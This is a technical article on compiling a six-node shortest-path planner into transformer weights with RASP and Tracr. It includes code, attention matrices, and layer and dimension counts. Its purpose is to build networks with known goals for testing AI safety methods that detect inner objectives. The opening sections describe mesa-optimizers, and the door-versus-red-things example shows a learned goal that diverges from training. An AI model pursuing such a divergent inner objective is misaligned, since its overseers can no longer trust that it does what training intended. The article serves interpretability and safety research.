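# Compiling search and planning algorithms into transformer weights with RASP and Tracr

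## What a compiled planner is and why one would build it

A compiled planner is a neural network that searches for a route to a goal, using weights calculated from a written program rather than learned in training. Weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes. In nearly all modern systems, training sets the weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what procedure the network carries out. With a compiler, a programmer writes the procedure, and the compiler calculates weights that carry it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes such a compiler for transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

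Interest in compiling planners in particular comes from AI safety. Some researchers worry that training may produce networks that use internal search to pursue goals of their own, and they want methods for finding such goals by inspecting a network's internals. To develop such a method, they need at least one network whose goal is already known. A compiled planner is a candidate because its builder wrote the search and the goal into the weights and knows where each one is.

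### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be names of places on a map in a planner. The network turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the token and its position in the sequence. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, which Lindner and colleagues describe as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

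Layers have two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At every position a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, the share is

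$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is the function that gives larger numbers larger shares. The head then averages the values using these shares and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at position $t$. If one comparison comes out far ahead of the rest, the head in effect copies information from a single position.

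The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies by a second matrix, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Leaving out a rescaling step that most models include, a whole layer amounts to two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

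A forward pass is one run from the input tokens through all the layers to the output. The weights are fixed, and only the contents of the residual stream change with the input. The number of layers is also fixed, so a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, which matters a good deal for search.

Training starts from random weights. The trainer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A compiler instead calculates the weights from a program. If the program contains a variable for the goal, the compiler reserves part of the residual stream for that variable and sets the matrices that write and read it. The resulting model runs like any other transformer, but its builder can label every dimension.

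### Optimizers and inner objectives

Claiming that a network searches requires a definition of search, and the usual starting point is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer, not the cap, compared ways to keep the water in. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

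Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. When the network it finds is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. Its inner objective, which they call the "mesa-objective", is whatever its own search uses to compare options. No programmer writes this objective down. Training favours any inner objective that leads to good results on the training examples. The difficulty, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that the inner objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to search for doors or for red things. If it learned to search for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red objects it would navigate competently to a red object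 instead of a door.

A six-node map is enough to reproduce the problem. Its nodes, A to F, are joined by six two-way links: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E, D–E and D–F. The planner receives its current node and outputs the next step on the shortest route to its goal. A planner with goal D and one with goal F give the same output from A, B, C and E, because every route from those nodes to F runs through D. They differ only at D and F. Someone who saw only the outputs from the other four nodes could not tell which of the two goals the planner had.

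A compiled planner is an optimizer whose author chose its inner objective. It is not strictly a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce it. Studying one therefore can't show how often training produces mesa-optimizers or which goals they end up with. However, it may use the same mechanism as a mesa-optimizer, and a detection method has to find that mechanism.

Some people would call an agent an optimizer based on its behavior, regardless of its mechanism. In the LessWrong discussion *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, one commenter points to a paper which states that it does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Another commenter, who believed they had written that sentence, had come to see the issue as a matter of definition and thought it reasonable to call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimizer even if it runs no explicit search. This looser definition may be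 good enough for predicting what an agent will do, but it is of little help here because, if reliable success is enough, there is nothing left to detect inside the network.

### What the builder has to supply

By this definition, a search needs four parts. The first is a set of options, which for the six-node planner are the nodes linked to the current one. The second is an objective, here a small number of remaining steps to the goal. The third is a model of consequences, in this case the list of links, because the program isn't given the number of remaining steps and has to work it out for each neighbouring node. The fourth is a choice rule that turns these step counts into one output, for example by taking the option with the fewest steps left.

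Suppose the planner is at A and the goal is F. Moving to B leaves two steps and moving to C leaves three, so the output is B. If the goal is E instead, moving to B still leaves two steps but moving to C leaves one, so the output is C. The links, the options and the choice rule are the same in both cases. The goal variable is the part of the network that holds F in the first case and E in the second.

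The definition from Hubinger and colleagues doesn't require the goal to be so easily replaceable. An optimizer could represent its objective explicitly and still have it entangled with everything else. Replaceability is an additional requirement, which some ordinary algorithms already meet. The draft notes *Searching for Search (old)* list "retargetability" among the features of search and give the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm that accepts any start and any end. The same notes distinguish selection, which tries several candidates and compares them, from control, which follows a single path and corrects along the way. A planner as meant here does selection, because at A it has to score both B and C before it moves.

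By this definition, according to Hubinger and colleagues, a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input independently, can never be a mesa-optimizer. The six-node map has 30 pairs of a current node and a different goal, each with exactly one correct next step. A programmer could write those 30 answers into a table and compile that instead. The result is a lookup twin, a compiled network that gives the same answers as the planner without any search. No behavioural test can distinguish the two, since they agree on every input. Changing the goal from outside does not distinguish them either, because the table also has an entry for the new goal.

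Some networks fall between the planner and its twin. A network might store precomputed distances between all pairs of nodes and only compare the neighbours of the current node when it runs. It has options, an objective and a choice rule, but most of the computation was done before the network existed. Hubinger and colleagues grant that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and their own doesn't specify how much of the work must happen during the run. A builder who wants to call the result a planner has to specify how much is required.

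### Why known cases matter

A method for finding a trained network's inner objective might return "search for red things". The network's behaviour cannot confirm this answer, as the planners for D and F show. We could check the network's internals, but at present what we find there often supports several answers.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed, such as a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Several different subnetworks reproduced the full network's behaviour without error. Incompatible algorithms also scored perfectly on a test in which the experimenter changes internal values and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers have also disagreed about how larger networks work. Barez and colleagues recount how one team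 explained the algorithm that networks learn for group operations (a family of problems from algebra), a second team found the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

Looking sensible is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a network's internal vectors into features that people can label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the features sparse autoencoders extract from transformers with random weights can score about as well for interpretability as those from trained ones. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers train to explain language models. They found in five model families that minor changes to the input flip the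 dominant features of these networks, which changes the explanation too.

One could instead use a closely studied trained network as the known case. The best candidate is probably a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how it stores and extends its plans, and they present it as a real mesa-optimizer. They also found a small mismatch between objectives, since training penalized every step but the values the network uses to compare plans do not depend on plan length. This network is far more realistic than anything compiled, but they describe their account of it as partial, and they could not label 21 of its 96 channels. If a detection method gave an unexpected result on this network, it would be hard to tell whether the method or the existing account was wrong.

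Ground truth here means knowledge of a network's mechanism that comes from constructing the network rather than interpreting it. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without ground truth to inventing a microscope lens without being able to test it on familiar shapes. Compiled networks provide known mechanisms for such tests, and Barez and colleagues list toy models with known mechanisms among the benchmarks the field could use. Construction establishes which algorithm the builder put in, but a second description might fit the same internal values, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all.

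Another worry is that compiled networks are too easy to interpret, mainly because they can avoid superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A compiler can give each of the six possible goals its own dimension, so that one number is enough to tell whether the goal is F. If the six goals are instead stored in a plane, as arrows 60 degrees apart, a measurement along the arrow for F also registers half strength when the goal is one of F's two neighbours. The largest reading still identifies the goal when only one is active at a time, but it may not once other variables share the plane. That large language models store their features this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, though many of the field's methods assume it.

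For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues advise treating a method's success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failure is more informative but not conclusive because, as they also note, some methods may depend on properties that only trained networks have.

The task is to build a six-node planner whose goal can be changed from F to E without altering any other part, and to show by testing its internals that it searches for a plan, unlike its lookup twin, which only retrieves one. The harder step is then to judge how much it proves about trained networks when a detector finds the goal in this planner.

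## Writing a planner as a RASP program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Each operation in this small language mirrors something that an attention head or a feed-forward layer can compute. Unlike ordinary programming languages, RASP leaves out steps that a transformer can't take, such as repeating an operation until some condition holds. Tracr compiles a slightly narrower version of RASP, which programmers write inside Python. The code below uses that version.

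### The operations

A variable in RASP is called an s-op, short for "sequence operator", and holds one value for each position in the input sequence. The two built-in s-ops are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. On the input "abac", `tokens` is [a, b, a, c] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3]. Strictly speaking, an s-op is a function that produces such a sequence from an input, so a RASP program computes nothing until it receives one.

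`Map` applies a function to each value. The expression `tokens == "a"` is shorthand for a `Map` and gives [true, false, true, false]. `SequenceMap` applies a function to two s-ops position by position. If the function pairs its inputs, `tokens` and `indices` give [(a, 0), (b, 1), (a, 2), (c, 3)]. Both operations correspond to feed-forward layers.

Moving information between positions takes two steps, which together correspond to an attention head. The first is `Select`. It takes one s-op as keys, another as queries, and a rule for comparing them, and it produces a selector, a table of which positions each position attends to. With `tokens` as both keys and queries and equality as the rule, "abac" gives

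$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row is for position 0, which holds an "a" and therefore selects itself and position 2. The rule compares one key with one query at a time, so whether position 0 selects position 2 can't depend on what position 3 holds. This restriction limits how the planner can be written.

The second step, `Aggregate`, takes a selector and an s-op and gives each position the mean of the values it has selected. Applied to the table above and `indices`, it gives [1, 1, 1, 3]. Position 0 receives the mean of 0 and 2, which is 1, the index of the unselected "b". To copy a value rather than average several, a program must therefore select exactly one position.

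`SelectorWidth` counts the selected positions instead. On the same table it gives [2, 1, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs. Weiss and colleagues derive it from `Aggregate` by having every position also select a start token, which carries the value 1 while all other positions carry 0. If a position selects $w$ positions besides the start token, `Aggregate` returns a mean of $1/(1+w)$, and a feed-forward layer can recover $w$ from it.

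These few operations are awkward to program with. In *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), GPT-4-turbo, the best language model of the time, wrote correct RASP for only 57 of 101 simple tasks, although it solved 96% of them in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models had seen little RASP in training. They also point out that RASP requires different kinds of algorithms, and sorting is a good example.

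### Counting in place of loops

A typical sorting program runs through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours until everything is in order. RASP has no loop whose length depends on the input. However, a number's place in the sorted list is simply the number of smaller numbers, and every position can count those at the same time:

```python
lower  = rasp.Select(rasp.tokens, rasp.tokens, rasp.Comparison.LT)
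rank   = rasp.SelectorWidth(lower)
fetch  = rasp.Select(rank, rasp.indices, rasp.Comparison.EQ)
result = rasp.Aggregate(fetch, rasp.tokens)
```

On the input [3, 5, 4, 2], the ranks are [1, 3, 2, 0]. In the third line, position 0 selects the position with rank 0, position 1 selects the one with rank 1, and so on. Each position selects exactly one position, so the mean equals the selected value and the result is [2, 3, 4, 5].

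This is the method in the program library that DeepMind (2022) published with Tracr. The version in Lindner and colleagues' paper uses "less than or equal" instead of "less than". The count for each number then includes the number itself, so every rank is one too high when positions are numbered from 0, and the library's version is the better one to copy.

Two equal numbers get the same rank, so the program needs a way to break ties. Weiss and colleagues break them by position, using a selector built from several others. Tracr doesn't support combining selectors this way, so DeepMind's library instead adds a small amount to each number, increasing the amount with each position. With steps of 0.2, the list [2, 4, 1, 2] becomes [2.0, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6], which has no duplicates and sorts into the right order.

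Counting also picks a maximum, which `Aggregate` can't do because it only takes means. If each position counts the scores higher than its own, the best candidate is the one with a count of zero:

```python
higher  = rasp.Select(score, score, rasp.Comparison.GT)
beaten  = rasp.SelectorWidth(higher)
top     = rasp.Select(beaten, beaten, lambda k, q: k == 0)
winner  = rasp.Aggregate(top, rasp.indices)
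```

For scores of [4, 9, 7] the counts are [2, 0, 1], and every position receives the answer 1, the position of the 9. Here `k` and `q` stand for key and query, and the rule ignores the query because the answer is the same for every position. Real attention could do this more directly, since softmax already favours the highest score. Weiss and colleagues sketch an operation, `select_best`, that would keep only the highest-scoring position among those selected. It would save a layer and two attention heads in one of their bracket-matching programs, but they treat it as a theoretical addition, and plain RASP lacks it.

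A RASP program shows that a task fits into a certain number of layers, but not how a trained network would do it. The sorting program needs two layers. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size to sort, average accuracy was 99.8%, and with one layer it was still 99.0%. The attention patterns suggested that the smaller networks took a shortcut by counting how often each of the 100 possible symbols occurred and working out the sorted list from the counts.

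### The six-node planner

The map from the previous section is easier to program with numbers than with letters. If A, C, E, D, B and F become nodes 1 to 6, in that order, the links are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–1 and 4–6. Nodes 1 to 5 form a ring, and node 6 links only to node 4.

The input has six positions, one for each node, with a "G" at the goal and a dash everywhere else. For goal 4, the input is `- - - G - -`. The program works out the next step from each of the six nodes at once, so the input doesn't include the current node. The user reads the answer at the current node's position.

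```python
LINKS = {(1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 1), (4, 6)}

def linked(a, b):
    return (a, b) in LINKS or (b, a) in LINKS

node = rasp.indices + 1
near = rasp.Select(node, node, lambda k, q: k == q or linked(k, q))
goal = rasp.tokens == "G"

def spread(reached):
    number = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda x: int(x), reached))
    share  = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(near, number, default=0))
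    return share > 0

reached  = goal
distance = rasp.Map(lambda g: 0 if g else 1, goal)
for _ in range(3):
    reached  = spread(reached)
    distance = rasp.SequenceMap(lambda d, r: d if r else d + 1,
                                distance, reached)

place = rasp.SequenceMap(lambda n, d: (n, d), node, distance)

def closer(k, q):
    one_step_less = linked(k[0], q[0]) and k[1] == q[1] - 1
    at_goal       = k == q and k[1] == 0
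    return one_step_less or at_goal

step      = rasp.Select(place, place, closer)
next_node = rasp.Aggregate(step, node)
```

`LINKS` and `linked` are plain Python and contain the map. The compiler uses them to calculate the weights, so the map is stored in the weights. The `node` line shifts the position numbers to start at 1. In `near`, every node selects itself and its neighbours, so node 1 selects nodes 1, 2 and 5. `goal` is true at the goal and false elsewhere, and it is the only part of the program that reads the input.

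The function `spread` carries out one round of the search, marking a node as reached if it or any of its neighbours was already reached. RASP has no "any" operation, so the function turns true and false into 1 and 0 and averages them over the node and its neighbours. It then checks whether the average is above zero, which happens when at least one of them was reached. DeepMind's library uses the same conversion to 0 and 1 and back in its program for checking brackets.

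Python runs the `for` loop while building the program, so the result is three copies of `spread` in a row, whatever the input, and not the kind of loop that RASP forbids. `distance` starts at 0 for the goal and 1 for every other node, and it goes up by one after each round in which the node is still unreached, so it ends up as the number of rounds needed to reach the node. The longest of the shortest routes on this map takes three steps, so three rounds are enough to reach every node. The third round never changes a distance here, but without it a node three steps away would get the same number as one with no route to the goal.

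The last part finds the neighbour that is one step closer to the goal. It must check one condition on node numbers and another on distances, but a Tracr selector can compare only one key s-op with one query s-op. Lindner and colleagues recommend pairing the values first, and `place` does this. When the goal is node 4, `place` holds (1, 2) at node 1, meaning that node 1 is at distance 2. The compiled network needs a separate dimension for every possible pair, which makes it larger. With six nodes and five possible distances, including a 4 for unreachable nodes, there are 30 pairs.

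### Working it by hand

The goal is node 4, so only node 4 starts as reached. In the first round, the averages at nodes 1 to 6 are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Node 4's average is 1/4 because it averages over itself and three neighbours, and only node 4 has been reached. After this round, nodes 3, 5 and 6 are also reached. The second round adds node 1 through node 5 and node 2 through node 3, and the third adds no nodes. The distances from nodes 1 to 6 to the goal are 2, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

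From node 1, the planner can move to node 2 or node 5. Node 2 is two steps from the goal and node 5 is one step away, so `step` selects node 5 and the output at node 1 is 5. Moving the goal mark to node 3 changes the distances to 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2 and the output at node 1 to 2.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 4: distance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
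| Goal 4: next node | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Goal 3: distance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal 3: next node | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Goal 6: distance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal 6: next node | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The outputs for goals 4 and 6 differ only at nodes 4 and 6, just as the outputs for D and F differed only at those two nodes in the lettered version. Thurnherr and Scheurer compared each of their programs with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, before and after compiling. The planner has only six valid inputs, one for each goal, so a builder can check all 36 output values.

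The program works only if `step` never selects two nodes at once, which the shape of the map guarantees. The two routes round the ring between any two of its nodes have lengths that add up to five, an odd number, so one is always shorter. Node 6 adds the same extra step to both routes. On a ring of four nodes, the two routes from node 1 to node 3 would be equally long, and `step` would select both node 2 and node 4. The program would then output their mean, 3, which is the goal itself, even though no link joins it to node 1. The problem is worse in Tracr, which stores node numbers as separate categories that it can't average, and the compiled network would give a wrong answer without any error message.

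The goal node needs its own rule. No neighbour can have a distance of −1, so without the `at_goal` condition this node would select nothing. According to DeepMind's documentation, every compiled network requires a start token at the beginning of the input so that a position that selects nothing still has something to attend to. The output would then be a default value instead of a node. That value could serve as a stop signal, but here the goal node selects itself and outputs its own number, which means "stay". Every output is then a real node, and a traveller who follows the outputs reaches the goal and stays there.

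Every link has length one, so the neighbour with the smallest distance is always exactly one step closer, and the planner can find it with a test for equality. The planner doesn't use the counting method for this because counting ranks all positions in one common list. Each node here has its own short list of candidates, and a selector can't compare two candidates for a third node.

A planner for a single current node could use counting. The input would also have to mark that node. Each of its neighbours would be scored by its distance to the goal, and all other nodes would get a large number such as 9. With goal 4 and current node 1, the scores for nodes 1 to 6 would be 9, 2, 9, 9, 1, 9. The planner would output node 5, which has the lowest score.

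### Does spreading distances count as search?

The code contains the four parts that the previous section said a search needs. The `linked` test inside `closer` provides the options by restricting the choice to neighbours. The model of consequences is `LINKS`, which `near` uses to work out how far each node is from the goal. The score for the objective is `distance`, which depends on `goal`. The choice rule is the rest of `closer` and the final `Aggregate` that copies out the answer.

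But the goal variable holds only part of the objective. The preference for getting closer comes from the `- 1` in `closer`. If a programmer changed it to `+ 1`, the planner would move away from the goal wherever it could. At node 5 with goal 4, for example, it would output node 1 instead of node 4. The goal variable would hold the same value in both versions. So a method that finds "node 4" inside the network has found what the objective refers to, but not yet whether the network approaches or avoids it.

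It is less clear whether the program searches. One reason to think it does is that it runs breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, outwards from the goal. After $t$ rounds, it has reached exactly the nodes with a route of at most $t$ steps to the goal, so it takes every short route into account. By the last step, the network has used the map and the current goal to score each option, and it outputs the one with the best score. That seems to satisfy the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, which allows the search to be over possible outputs instead of whole plans.

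On the other hand, the network never represents a route. It doesn't propose a plan and reject it for a better one, and it computes the same distances whichever node the traveller is at. Even the final step checks nodes 2 and 5 separately against the distance at node 1, rather than comparing them with each other. One could describe the process as a signal that spreads from the goal and a traveller who follows it back to its source, which is closer to what the notes on search called control than to selection.

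The first reading is more convincing for single steps, since the program scores the options during the run and uses the scores to choose its output. The second reading is right for whole plans, and a program that lists complete routes and compares them would be a clearer case. On either reading, the spreading rounds distinguish this planner from the previous section's network with stored distances, whose program could use the same `closer`.

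Such differences between programs can be large inside the network, even when the behaviour is nearly the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They built the programs as transformers, made 100 variants of each, and measured how hard the programs were to tell apart by their internal vectors, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A detector that recognizes a planner by its spreading distances might therefore miss one that compares complete routes, even if both always choose the same next step.

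## Turning the program into weights with Tracr

So far the planner is only a Python program. Tracr turns it into a network with a single call, shown here in the form that Lindner and colleagues document:

```python
from tracr.compiler import compiling

model = compiling.compile_rasp_to_model(
    next_node, vocab={"-", "G"}, max_seq_len=6, compiler_bos="BOS")

out = model.apply(["BOS", "-", "-", "-", "G", "-", "-"])
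```

The compiler needs the program's last variable, the tokens that can appear in the input, and the maximum input length. For goal 4, `out.decoded` should contain the start token followed by 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, which are the next steps from nodes 1 to 6. `out` also contains the residual stream and the attention scores.

### Operations and their values

Tracr works backwards from `next_node` to build a graph of every operation the result depends on. It merges consecutive `Map` operations into one, which removes `goal` from the planner. The program defines `goal` from the tokens and uses it only in the two `Map` operations that create the first `number` and the first `distance`. Tracr computes both directly from the tokens instead, so the compiled network has no `goal` dimension. The goal is in the input token, and the first layer copies it into two variables. Changing the goal after that layer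 requires changing both copies. If only `number` changed, the search would spread from the new goal while the old goal still had distance 0.

Next, Tracr lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It applies each function to every combination of its inputs' values, without checking whether the combination can occur. For example, the planner's first `distance` is 0 or 1. The list of possible values grows to 0, 1, 2 after one round and runs from 0 to 4 after three.

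According to Lindner and colleagues, these lists always include every value that occurs, though they may also include values that don't. The released code doesn't always do this for averages. For `share`, the average over a node and its neighbours, it lists only 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. In the second round with goal 4, node 3 has a share of 2/3, which isn't on the list. This does no harm here because the planner only checks whether the share is above zero, but a program that relied on the exact share could give wrong results.

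The lists determine how much space each variable takes up. By default Tracr uses a categorical encoding, which has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. Node 4 is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A numerical encoding stores the value as a number in a single dimension. Tracr can average only numerical variables, and its selectors accept only categorical ones, so `spread` converts back and forth in every round.

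### The neighbour matrix

Tracr turns each selector into a query-key matrix, which holds the score for every pair of a query value and a key value. The score is 1 if the selector's rule accepts the pair and 0 if not. For `near`, this matrix is simply the map, with each node counted as its own neighbour:

$$N = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1&0&0&1&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1&1&1\\ 1&0&0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

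Row 4 has ones in columns 3, 4, 5 and 6, because node 4 links to nodes 3, 5 and 6. If $e_i$ is the categorical vector for node $i$, the product $e_i^\top N e_j$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$. An attention head already computes products of this kind, so it can look up any entry of the map.

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero attention, so Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 to widen the gaps between them. It also gives the start token a score of 0.5 before this multiplication. If a position selects anything, the selected positions score 100 and the start token, at 50, gets practically nothing. If a position selects nothing, the start token has the highest score and gets nearly all the attention. Without the start token, softmax would spread the attention evenly over all positions, as if the position had selected everything.

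For node 4, each of the four selected positions gets a share of

$$\frac{e^{100}}{4e^{100} + e^{50} + 2} \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

and the start token gets about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. In the first round with goal 4, the head therefore returns the same average as the hand calculation, $(0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25$. The node isn't a quarter reached in any sense. The 4 in the denominator only reflects how many positions the head averages over, and the next step has to remove it.

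On a valid input, no head in the planner needs the start token, because every node selects something in both `near` and `step`. If the input contained no "G", every distance would be 4, so no node would have a closer neighbour and all six positions would attend to the start token.

### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

The feed-forward layer turns the average back into true or false with a threshold. The smallest positive value on the compiler's list is 1/6, so the threshold $t$ lies halfway between 0 and 1/6, at 1/12. With $x$ as the share and $\sigma$ as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, two hidden units make the step:

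$$\sigma\big(100(x - t) + 1\big) - \sigma\big(100(x - t)\big)$$

For $x = 0.25$ this is $17.67 - 16.67 = 1$, so the node counts as reached. Every share above 0.25 also gives 1, including the 2/3 missing from the list. For $x = 0$ both terms are zero, so the result is 0.

Categorical variables need no threshold. A `Map` becomes a lookup table in which each input value switches on the dimension of its output value. A `SequenceMap` has two inputs, so its first matrix and the nonlinearity compute one hidden unit for each pair of values, $\sigma(x_i + y_j - 1)$. This unit is 1 if the first variable has value $i$ and the second has value $j$, and 0 otherwise. The second matrix then maps the unit to the output for that pair.

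The planner uses this construction for `place`. Of its 30 pairs, 6 contain the unused distance 4, and only 21 ever occur. A builder could use only 24 dimensions by leaving out the third round.

The query-key matrix for `step` is 30 by 30. Only 54 of its 900 entries are ones: 48 for moves along a link to a node one step closer, and 6 for staying at the goal. Changing the `- 1` in `closer` to `+ 1` makes the planner move away from its goal, and has the same effect as transposing this matrix. The preference for approaching the goal is therefore in the weights, while the goal's location is in the activations.

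### Layers and dimensions

Tracr next arranges the parts in layers. Attention always comes before the feed-forward part within a layer, and every part has to come after the parts whose results it uses. Finding the smallest possible arrangement is a hard optimization problem in general, so Tracr uses a simple rule. It finds the length of the longest chain of operations from the input to each part and puts parts with equal lengths in the same layer. It then merges two neighbouring layers if the first contains only attention parts and the second only feed-forward parts. If a layer has no attention parts or no feed-forward parts, Tracr fills that half with zeros, which leave the residual stream unchanged.

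Applied to the planner, this rule gives nine layers:

| Layer | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | `node`, first `number`, first `distance` |
| 2 | `share`, round 1 | `reached`, round 1; `number` for round 2 |
| 3 | `share`, round 2 | `distance`, round 1 |
| 4 | nothing | `reached`, round 2; `number` for round 3 |
| 5 | `share`, round 3 | `distance`, round 2 |
| 6 | nothing | `reached`, round 3 |
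| 7 | nothing | `distance`, round 3 |
| 8 | nothing | `place` |
| 9 | `next_node` | nothing |

Six of the 18 halves do nothing. The arrangement is also longer than necessary, since layer 3 could already compute `reached` for round 2 right after its attention half produces the average. With changes like this, the same operations would fit into seven layers. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is correct but sometimes wasteful.

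Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer:

| Variable | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Tokens: dash, G, start and padding | 4 |
| `indices` | 6 |
| A constant 1 | 1 |
| `node` | 6 |
| `number` and `share`, three of each | 6 |
| `reached`, three rounds | 6 |
| `distance`, at the start and after each round | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| `place` | 30 |
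| `next_node` | 6 |
| **Total** | **79** |

These figures are hand calculations from the compiler's published rules, so anyone who builds the planner should check them against the compiled model. By the same calculation, a version with two rounds would need seven layers and 64 dimensions.

Finally, Tracr writes the numbers into ordinary weight matrices. It splits each query-key matrix into separate query and key matrices, because that is how transformers store them, and adds zeros wherever a matrix has to be larger than its contents. The paper's simplest example, which calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", needs 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input.

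The planner's residual stream is sparse. At most 19 of the 79 dimensions can be non-zero at any position, and the dimensions for `place` stay empty until layer 8. Trained networks probably reuse their dimensions much more, which is one reason Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing compiled networks. The sparseness is convenient for a builder because `distance` after round 2 is always in the same four dimensions.

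### What Tracr leaves out

RASP lets programmers combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr supports this only in simple cases where both selectors compare the same variables. Adding two selectors' query-key matrices gives a score of 2 where both rules hold, 1 where one holds and 0 where neither does. This works for "and" if the start token scores 1.5, because only positions that satisfy both rules then score higher. For "or", positions with scores of 1 and 2 should get equal attention, but the multiplication by 100 gives practically all of it to those with 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other matrix solves this in general when the two selectors use separate variables. After a reader on LessWrong corrected an early draft, they agreed that "and" should be easy to support, but the final paper still leaves it out.

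This makes the planner considerably larger. With "and", `step` could combine a selector on `node` with one on `distance`, and the program wouldn't need `place`. The network would shrink from 79 to 49 dimensions and lose a layer. The `at_goal` rule would have to be removed because it is an "or". The goal node would then attend to the start token, and the builder would have to read the goal node's empty output as "stop". The difference is greater on larger maps. With 100 nodes and 20 possible distances, `place` would take 2,000 dimensions, while `node` and `distance` would take 120 together.

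Tracr also fixes the maximum input length when it compiles. Since every node has its own position, a planner for six nodes can't accept a seventh, and a new map requires recompiling. Longer inputs also require a lower threshold. With 100 nodes it would be 1/200, and the formula above would give 0.5 for a share of zero, so unreached nodes would count as half reached. A steeper step would fix this, but the code's documentation advises against factors above 100 because very large weights cause numerical problems.

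Most language models use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Tracr can compile networks with causal masking, but the examples in the main part of the paper don't use it, and the planner wouldn't work with it. With goal 4, nodes 1 to 3 come before the goal in the input, so they couldn't receive its signal. Nodes 5 and 6 would still work. A causal planner could repeat the six nodes in the input for every round, so that each copy reads from the one before it, but this would make the input longer.

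The compiled model also omits layer normalization, as did the formulas in the first section. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector at each position and divides by its spread. In the planner, this would change the 0.25 at node 4 by an amount that depends on everything else stored there, so the threshold would no longer be in the right place. Leaving it out makes the planner easier to build but less like the models that detection methods are meant for.

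The released code can average only variables whose values are 0 and 1, so a planner can't average travel costs. The planner also has to store costs as categories to compare them in a selector.

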